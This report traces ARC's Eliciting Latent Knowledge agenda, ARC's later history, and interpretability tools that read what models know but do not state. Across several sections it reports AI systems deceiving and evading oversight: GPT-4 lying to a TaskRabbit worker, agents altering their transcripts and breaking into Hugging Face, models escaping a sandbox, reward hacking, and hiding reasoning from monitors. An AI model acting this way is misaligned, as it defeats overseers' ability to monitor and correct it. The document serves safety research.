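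A single neuron shows how the two could be combined. Suppose a researcher has T examples of the input to a ReLU, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean close to zero. Running the neuron on every example and averaging the outputs gives a squared error of about 0.34/T. Using the examples only to estimate the mean, then calculating the average output with a formula, gives about 0.25/T. The second method therefore needs roughly a quarter less data for the same precision. But it requires knowing beforehand that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody has such a simple description of real conversations. Winer also makes one exception to his argument about the outside world, for the possibility that somebody has planted misleading examples in the data.

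## What reached the developers' tests of deployed models

ARC's estimators work on wide networks with random weights, so nobody can use them to find out what a commercial model knows. Developers have developed other ways to look for what a model knows but doesn't state, and some of these closely resemble ELK. The resemblance doesn't show that the ELK report influenced them, because a developer that catches its model hiding something has reason to look inside it anyway.

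One test of ELK's influence is whether a paper or a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) cites the ELK report or names its problem. By this test, work that has a similar aim but gives a different reason for it only resembles ELK. The test can mislead, since authors may cite the report out of courtesy and researchers can carry ideas from one project to another. For example, Burns, who had related his label-free method to ELK, later co-wrote the paper on internal coherence maximization, a method that helped train an assistant based on an Anthropic model.

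The vocabulary has spread among researchers. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a survey of the field in 2025, lists nine papers under "extracting latent knowledge" and eleven under lie and deception detectors. It defines the first category as decoding a model's "true" beliefs from its activations even when its output is deceptive or false. That definition omits the condition ARC cared about most, that people may be unable to check the answer.

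### Asking one model about another

A paper that clearly passes the test is *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which cites the ELK report in connection with models that represent information they don't reveal. It concerns activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them to work as follows:

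1. Run the target model, the one under inspection, on a prompt and save some of its activations.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation and a question, such as whether a film review is positive.
3. Add each saved activation to the oracle's own internal state at its placeholder.
4. Let the oracle answer in words.

In the third step, if h is the saved activation and r is the oracle's state, the new state is

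r + (|r| / |h|) × h.

The fraction rescales h to the length of r, so only the direction of h matters. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that replacing r with h instead had made the states about 100,000 times longer during training.

An oracle does the job of ELK's reporter and has the same weakness, because it learns only from questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about one million constructed examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received and the text around a saved activation.

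*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes how further training can make an oracle less reliable. An oracle trained on the activations of Taboo models can start to miss particular concepts. A developer who adapts an oracle to a suspicious model could therefore make the oracle worse at finding what the model conceals.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model, built for the purpose, believes it is being tested. The researchers take activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. Because an oracle may favour whichever word comes last, they ask in both orders and also average the results, which cancels out that preference. For example, with invented numbers, if "evaluation" scores 1.5 points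 above "deployment" when it comes last and 0.5 points below when it comes first, the average favours evaluation by 0.5 points.

### Descriptions that a second model must decode

Anthropic has used another activation reader on a model it was about to release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for a close match, so it needs no labeled data.

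The design closely resembles a 2022 contest proposal to reward a reporter for helping a second AI reconstruct the predictor's state, which ARC rejected because the reporter might use a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful text. They still found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and that the descriptions included details such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied them.

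People can check facts in the descriptions, such as a user's occupation. These results are good evidence that the descriptions contain readable information, but some of the wording could still mean something to the second model that no person would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better than the baselines when they had access to the descriptions, sometimes without seeing the data that had trained the model to misbehave.

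### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, takes its framework from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a document of outside comments, Anthropic credits a model developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with inspiring much of the work. The paper resembles ELK, but the source Anthropic acknowledges is a different one.

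Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. If h is the activation at some layer and h_last is the state at the final layer, then

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h)).

The derivative measures how much a small change in h alters the final state. U is the model's own matrix for converting that state into word scores, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

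The average covers positions in the text and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining data, so the lens picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, not how the model used it in one case. Suppose nudging h raises the score for "fake" by 3 points in one prompt and does nothing in the other 999. The average effect is 0.003, so the word barely registers. If the nudge has the same effect in every prompt, the average is 3.

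The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the count, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that were absent from the model's output, and "fake" and "fictional" when the model apparently recognised a test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed. This is stronger evidence than a reading alone because it shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour.

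They also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One exploited known biases in the systems that scored it, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The lens is least useful for the kind of knowledge ELK was about. It works with single words from the model's vocabulary, its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and most of what the model represents lies outside the space it covers. But when the researchers suppressed the part the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. A deliberate plan to deceive might therefore be easier to detect than background knowledge about the world.

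They then trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement, so the representations had contributed to it. But training what the model would say also changed what the lens found, so a developer who trains against the lens would have to check that behaviour changes too.

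### Probes, confessions and audits

Probes need less computation because they use activations the model produces anyway. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what people wanted. It offers probes as a way to detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. The finding doesn't establish the title's claim, because the signal might reflect either the model's knowledge that it is cheating or some feature of situations in which cheating is possible.

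Training a model to confess removes the need for a separate reader. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, which train a language model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. One adapter also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. But researchers can score a confession only if they already know the model's faults, so this result shows only that the method carries over from one set of known faults to another.

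The same limit applies to audits, in which people or AI agents investigate a model for hidden aims. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026, contains 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. Two months earlier, Anthropic had tested its pre-release audits on models trained for overt sabotage of the company, which is easier to detect than concealed sabotage, and concluded that the audits could catch them.

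In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, proposes training one model to answer questions about another. He would train it on a large collection of experiments on the other model, reward it on oversight tasks with verified answers, and then teach it to answer in ordinary language. One of his example questions is whether a model has an objective that it would not admit to if asked directly. Training a model to answer such questions is very close to asking for an honest reporter, and the verified answers again come from questions that somebody can check.

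| Work | What it tries to find | Relation to ELK |
|---|---|---|
| *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* | A secret word | Cites the ELK report |
| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | Whether a model believes it is being tested | Asks a reporter's kind of question |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | A description of any activation | Resembles a 2022 contest proposal |
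| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Words the model is disposed to say | Credits neuroscience |
| Goodfire | Signs of reward hacking | Responds to cheating by AI agents |
| Steinhardt | Answers about another model's aims | Resembles the reporter |

### Written reasoning as a weaker guide

Recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this text, which gives developers a simpler source of information than activations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that reasoning models do not always describe their reasoning accurately. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that year calling such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

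OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 provided stronger evidence. According to The Stack, the model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the chain of thought, with Astra scoring lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Forkast reported that controllability, a measure of how far a model can shape its written reasoning when told to, rose from 16.1 per cent in Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. A model with more control over its written reasoning can hide more from a monitor, though Forkast called the rise an improvement.

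OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide more but not that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. In its tests overall, Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

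Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

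Anthropic has found a similar change in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He gives this as one reason for the change in his team's priorities that he announced on December 3, 2026. The team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

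The older programme was closer to ARC's hope of explaining everything a network computes. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which brings the new priorities closer to ELK's original question. His reasons for the change are recent incidents and the decline of written reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, had described a similar move towards practical problems on existing models in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

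### What developers cannot check

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Investigators urgently needed to find out what the agents had known. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published investigations. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the agents' message board. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

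The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. OpenAI said its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time.

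Saved activations would have given the investigators something the agents had not written for a reader, but not an answer key like the one researchers have for quirky models. After a real incident, a probe might indicate that an agent knew it was attacking a real company, but nobody would have an independent record of what it knew. Investigators could compare several methods or, if they still had the model, test whether removing a representation changes its behavior.

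The same uncertainty affects tests before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than previous recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement might come from the model recognising tests better.

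A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

OpenAI also watches for signs of misalignment during training and in its own staff's use of models, and has new models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. These methods can cover far more situations than an experiment with a known secret, and they can catch an agent that disables a security alert. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. In its account, OpenAI discusses what models do and does not mention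 ELK or reading activations.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

Outside reviewers have depended on what developers choose to show them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's August report using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, after Anthropic's later announcement about access for independent evaluators.

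## The Alignment Research Center, 2021 to 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started as a nonprofit with one person, Paul Christiano. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, spent part of the next few months planning and doing some theoretical research, and announced ARC on 26 April in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (paulfchristiano, 2021). METR, the group that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, started as an ARC project.

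His immediate goal was to have a small team working productively on the theory of intent alignment. He thought there was a good chance this would bring big improvements within a few years, and a good chance that leading AI laboratories would put them into practice. He also expected ARC, perhaps quite soon, to build and study the techniques that came out of the theory, help laboratories adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy. He didn't mention latent knowledge, which became the subject of ARC's first report that December.

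### The first researchers and the first grants

At the beginning of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. It wanted to hire one or two more, and hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. In its hiring notice, *ARC is hiring!*, it looked above all for people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. Applicants did not need a research background. They had a two-hour remote interview and then a day at the office in Berkeley, with a longer trial where that was practical. Full-time salaries ran from $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and interns earned $15,000 a month.

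Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on ARC lists a total of over $260,000 from the funder by that July, presumably the same grant. The grant would have covered one researcher's salary for eight to 21 months at the rates ARC was advertising. ARC awarded $274,000 in contest prizes that year, more than the grant, so it must have had other income.

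The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave nearly five times as much, $1.25 million, enough to pay one researcher's salary for three to eight years. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. ARC said that it would return the money, but that statement doesn't establish when the money went back or who received it.

### The evaluations project

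ARC also tested what existing AI models could do, through a project called ARC Evals. Its leader was Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano on obfuscated arguments in debate. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked ARC to find out whether the model had abilities that would help it gain power. The testers examined whether GPT-4 could make plans, copy itself, acquire resources, hide on a server and carry out phishing attacks, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information.

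One test included a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. When the worker became suspicious, the model claimed to be a person with impaired vision. The test showed that GPT-4 could deceive a person during a task, but OpenAI reported that in these preliminary tests the model was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown on its own.

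ARC's theory and evaluations groups did separate work. Christiano, Xu and the other theorists used mainly written arguments and mathematics to study whether any training method could make a model report what it knows. Barnes's team gave commercial models tasks and watched what they did. The team did not need a solution to ELK, because it already knew that GPT-4's claim to be a person with poor eyesight was false. News reports that credit "ARC" with testing GPT-4 refer to the evaluations team, and the result has no bearing on whether the theorists' ideas work.

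The evaluations team became an independent nonprofit in December 2023, according to *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, and took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research. Barnes is its chief executive. Christiano was a technical adviser and board member at METR, but he is no longer affiliated with it, according to *Paul Christiano*, his profile on METR's website. METR gives neither a date nor a reason. After the separation, only the theory group remained at ARC.

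### Christiano in government, Hilton at ARC

Christiano left in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that sets technical standards. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and he served there under two administrations. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he worked on testing the most capable AI models, including for abilities that matter to national security, and on ways to reduce the risks. On his website, Christiano calls himself the former technical lead of the institute and its successor, while others have called him technical director or head of safety.

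Jacob Hilton led ARC in his absence. He was still its executive director in December 2025, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics, from the University of Leeds. He had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaling laws (how a model's performance changes with its size and training) and interpretability. His background in mathematics and machine learning suited ARC, which was starting to test its theory on neural networks.

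Christiano remained involved in the research after his departure. He and Hilton were both co-authors of two of the three 2024 papers described in earlier sections, one on the errors of heuristic estimators and one on backdoors, though some of this joint work may date from before Christiano left. Hilton also co-wrote the third paper, on rare outputs.

| Year | Changes in staff | Main output |
|---|---|---|
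| 2021 | Christiano starts alone in April; Xu joins | The ELK report |
| 2022 | Two research staff at the start of the year | The prize contest; the paper on the presumption of independence; the plan for anomaly detection |
| 2023 | David Matolcsi joins the theory group in October; the evaluations team leaves in December | The evaluations team's tests of GPT-4 |
| 2024 | Christiano leaves for government | Papers on estimators' errors, backdoors and rare outputs |
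| 2025 | Matolcsi leaves in January; Hilton is executive director | The matching sampling principle |
| 2026 | Christiano returns; ARC has five full-time researchers in September | An estimator that beats sampling on random networks; the AlgZoo collection; a public contest |

In September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer as its full-time researchers. Harshita Khera was the only person listed under operations. Xu, the first researcher to join Christiano, was no longer on the list.

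The theory group had one researcher in April 2021, two in early 2022 and five in September 2026. These counts don't show its size in between. They leave out Matolcsi, for example, who worked there for about 15 months.

Counting full-time researchers also understates how many people did the work. On its blog, the Alignment Research Center credits one project to "several researchers at, visitors to and collaborators of ARC" and names six people, including Zihao Chen, George Robinson and Matolcsi. None of the six was on the staff list in September 2026. Visitors can help a small group produce more, but it loses people who know a problem well when their visits end.

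Very few people control ARC. Christiano is its executive director and president and one of its three board members. The other two are Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored the 2018 paper on the amplification experiments and runs Redwood Research.

### Christiano's return

By July 2026, Christiano's website listed him as executive director of ARC. Hilton remained vice president of research. Christiano said ARC's research would be his main focus for the next six months, but he would still spend some time advising governments and AI developers and might do more of that later.

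He explained why he had chosen a theoretical project when so much other safety work was urgent. If current methods of aligning AI stop working, he expects people to have months or years to find new ones, not decades. Immediate threats would take up much of their attention during that time, and AI systems might still be poor at the conceptual research required, so he wants to do some of it in advance. He thinks this is possible because the systems of 2026 closely resemble what he predicted in an essay ten years earlier, and he expects the step from these systems to superhuman AI to be no bigger than the changes since he wrote it.

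Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly over the next few months. ARC advertised for researchers and for two new kinds of staff. One was a chief of staff, who would handle hiring, funding, communication and everything else except the direction of research, so that Christiano would not have to.

The other new post was an automation lead, an engineer who would build better tools for all of ARC's researchers, make their use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. The researchers already relied heavily on AI assistance, and Christiano wanted ARC to automate its own work as quickly as possible. ARC had encouraged the use of language models in the contest it opened in June, which was a small trial of the same idea.

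The September staff list still had only five researchers, but it was too soon to judge the plan, which Christiano had announced that summer. ARC had also hoped for significant growth in 2022, but more than four years after the September list, the theory group had only three more researchers.

### The OpenAI board

On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company he had left in 2021. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which oversees safety and security across OpenAI. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he is joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

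In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, which he subjectively put at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He did not think that OpenAI or the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he did not mean his decision as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's safety practices. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

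After the appointment, he remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation described him as ARC's founder without mentioning that he was running it, and he did not mention ARC in his own statement.

Later accounts show that he kept the post at ARC:

- On 20 September ARC still listed him as executive director.
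- In October the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), reported that he held the ARC, CAISI and OpenAI posts at the same time.
- The biography for his lectures in Toronto on 9 to 11 November, in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, describes him as ARC's executive director and the leader of its research.
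- On 16 November Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as the head of ARC, speaking as a private citizen.
- Later that month Rob Wiblin, introducing the published lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), called leading ARC his "primary role today".

None of these accounts gives details of how he divides his time among these posts. His duties at ARC overlap less directly with his OpenAI role than his CAISI duties do, because ARC does not judge companies' models as CAISI does. But ARC wants developers to use its methods one day, and Christiano now helps oversee one of the largest developers. Anyone weighing a future OpenAI endorsement of ARC's methods would have to consider his ties to both organizations.

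### What ARC said it was working on

ARC's descriptions of its own work became narrower over five years. The table includes the founding announcement and the early recruitment notice because they are the clearest statements of ARC's aims in those years. The last two rows come from copies of ARC's home page.

| Date | Text | Current work | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Founding announcement | Theoretical research on intent alignment | Improvements that leading laboratories would adopt |
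| Early 2022 | Recruitment notice | Algorithms and counterexamples, as in the ELK report | Strategies that work however far developers scale up AI and however models work inside |
| September 2025 | Home page | Formalising explanations of how neural networks behave | Identifying when a new input may lead to anomalous behaviour |
| June 2026 | Home page | Outperforming random sampling at understanding networks' outputs | Producing robustly aligned systems |

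In September 2025 the Alignment Research Center still described its work in terms of mechanistic anomaly detection, though it did not use the name. It wanted to formalise explanations so that it could recognise inputs that might make a model behave abnormally. By June 2026 it had replaced that purpose on its home page with a more general one, to produce aligned systems. This matches Winer's account of the plan that month, in which anomaly detection is the only optional part.

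The stated task also changed from finding a good definition of an explanation, where progress is hard to measure, to finding an estimator that beats sampling, which an outsider can check.

Both versions of the home page contain the worst-case rule and the reference to the ELK report, and they describe ARC's future plans in the same words. The plans include experimental work, collaboration with industry laboratories, forecasting, and policy on how companies deploy models. Christiano's 2021 announcement gave much the same list. ARC says it will stay with theoretical problems until it grows enough to branch out or becomes more pessimistic about solving them. Of these activities, it has so far done mainly the experiments.

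The two copies of the home page show that ARC changed the wording between September 2025 and June 2026, but its researchers may have changed their priorities earlier. They began studying rare outputs in 2024, while the home page was still about anomalies.

### Did new people bring new research?

In 2022 ARC made its largest change of method, turning from training honest reporters to formal explanations. The change had little to do with staff, since Christiano and Xu, two of the three people who wrote the ELK report, were still there. The report had already described an early form of the new approach as the most exciting one available. The loss of the FTX grant is also an unlikely cause, because ARC had moved almost all its work to explanations by the month FTX collapsed.

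The departure of the evaluations team in 2023 also seems to have had little effect on the theoretical work. The theorists had been working on explanations before the separation and published papers on them the following year. The separation may have given Christiano more time for theory, but only for a few months before he left for government.

The turn towards measurable targets in 2024 and 2025 is stronger evidence of staff influence. It came while Christiano was in government and Hilton was leading ARC. Hilton had done experimental research at OpenAI, and he co-wrote the study of rare outputs that started ARC's work on estimating what networks do. It is reasonable to infer that a leader with his background would prefer a goal that experiments could test.

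The change of target has another possible explanation. In 2024 Christiano, Hilton and their colleagues tried to define a good estimator by its average error over a collection of problems, and concluded that this was unlikely to work. After that result, researchers of any background might have looked for a target that did not depend on having the right definition. And one of the main tools for the new target, cumulant propagation, dates from 2022, when Christiano was in charge.

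Christiano's decisions after his return also count against a purely personal explanation. If competing with sampling had been only Hilton's preference, a new director might have dropped it, but Christiano kept the goal and helped to launch the contest for better estimators. He did change other parts of the plan. For instance, he required ARC to explain every logical fact that a network relies on, after Matolcsi, a former employee, had criticised the earlier, looser rule. Matolcsi's criticism and Christiano's own judgement both seem to have influenced the plan, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

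It seems most likely that Hilton's leadership made ARC's work more experimental and easier to check, while the long-term direction had been set before he took over. New researchers probably did more to change what ARC could achieve than to change its goals. The 2026 paper on estimating the output of wide random networks lists Wilson Wu and Lecomte as its first two authors, and neither had helped write the ELK report or the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence.

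## How researchers judge the agenda's progress and prospects

Several people have estimated ARC's chances of success, and all those in the table below were working at ARC or had recently left. Outsiders had little information on which to base an estimate. Matolcsi takes some of the blame for this, because soon after joining he offered to describe ARC's plans publicly but never managed to do so in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He published nothing until he had left.

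| Date | Who | What the estimate covers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano, founder | A worst-case solution to ELK | About 50% |
| 2021 | Christiano | Major progress on ELK within a year | 25% |
| 2022 | Xu, then one of two researchers | Solving all of ELK in the worst case | "Maybe 1/3rd" |
| 2025 | ARC's staff, as Matolcsi understood them | Success of the ambitious plan | 10–20% |
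| 2025 | Matolcsi, former researcher | Success of the ambitious plan | About 0% |
| 2026 | Christiano, executive director | ARC's most ambitious goals, before AI makes its researchers unnecessary | About 10% |

The later figures are lower, but they are estimates of a different outcome. In 2021 and 2022, Christiano and Xu were estimating the chance of finding a training method for an honest reporter. Christiano's 2026 figure is his estimate of the chance that ARC will find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. ARC would also have to do this by a deadline, so the effort would count as a failure if its ideas were right but took too long to develop.

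### What a 10 per cent chance is worth

Christiano had reason to sound hopeful, since he gave the 10 per cent figure in a post that also advertised jobs at ARC, but the figure is modest for that purpose. He justified the work as a backup, guessing that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI have a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Christiano sorts most current research into three kinds: shaping how models generalise from training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He expects projects of the same kind to fail together. For example, if very capable models end up pursuing whatever was rewarded in training, however developers train them, then every attempt to shape generalisation will fail. Better detection would reveal the problem but not fix it. Developers could slow down, but Christiano thinks a four-year delay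 is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. The reduction is much less than a tenth of the risk because success would not remove all the danger and some of the progress might happen without ARC. To use invented figures, if success would halve the risk and ARC's present work raises the chance of success by four percentage points, the work cuts the risk by 2 per cent of its value, from 20 per cent to 19.6. He considers this a good return for such a small group.

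Matolcsi admitted that a figure of about zero might sound overconfident. He said that, with so much at stake, any higher number would have persuaded him to keep working at ARC, so he had to go by his own judgement of the plan. His estimate therefore means that the chance was too small for him to act on, which is a weaker claim than saying success is impossible. He gave up his job over this view, and he has less reason than Christiano to speak well of the plan. He now works for the European AI Office, though he wrote in a personal capacity. ARC supported his writing and presents his posts on its blog.

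Matolcsi was judging the plan as he knew it when he left in January 2025. When Christiano answered him in 2026, Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it. He has not said whether the revised plan would change his estimate.

### Two bets about explanation

Christiano bases ARC's hopes on two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. For example, a physicist might simulate billiard balls, expecting them to spread evenly over the table, and find more of them on one side. Or a search algorithm expected to solve 1 per cent of random puzzles might solve 99 per cent. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough that their calculations roughly matched the experiment.

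Large neural networks are the exception. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 random maths problems and measure how many it solves, but nobody can calculate that number from its weights. Christiano believes that such a model differs from the physicist's systems only in complexity, and that the bet is very likely to succeed. The most difficult case for his view is the Hadamard conjecture, for which ARC found no simple argument. His examples may also make the bet look better than it is, because physicists and mathematicians tend to study systems they have some hope of understanding, while training selects a network for its performance, whether or not anyone could explain it.

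The other bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano hopes this is true but thinks it is less than 50% likely. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex ones, so he hopes that a well-designed search could use gradient descent to explain them too. In 2022 he had no simple argument that such a search was feasible, and his 2026 argument is an analogy with the history of mathematics, so the case for this bet has not become much stronger.

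ARC has so far failed to explain its network with 432 parameters. This is discouraging but limited evidence, because ARC is betting on an automatic search for explanations, and nobody has built one.

Christiano thinks the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan is specific enough that its failure would be noticeable. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that it will know within six to twelve months of his return, or by about the summer of 2027. Mike Winer of ARC expects it will be years before the organisation can test ways of training a model towards a chosen definition of good behaviour, so a good result in 2027 would show only that the plan is still viable.

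### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay that offered new evidence from outside ARC about how hard neural networks are to explain. He argued that individual neurons in large networks are mostly understandable. Many researchers had believed that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because it has more concepts than neurons. Their best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

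Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. He describes a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron starts with one meaning and picks up related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64. The mixture looked arbitrary until he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, and found words related to "pr" in both.

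His numbers come from two language models:

- In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.
- In Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can respond.

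The earlier figure of 1.7 per cent and the later figure of 90 per cent are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the test of what counts as understood all differ. For GPT-2 XL, a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, but a stricter rule for "one main meaning" could change the result by much more.

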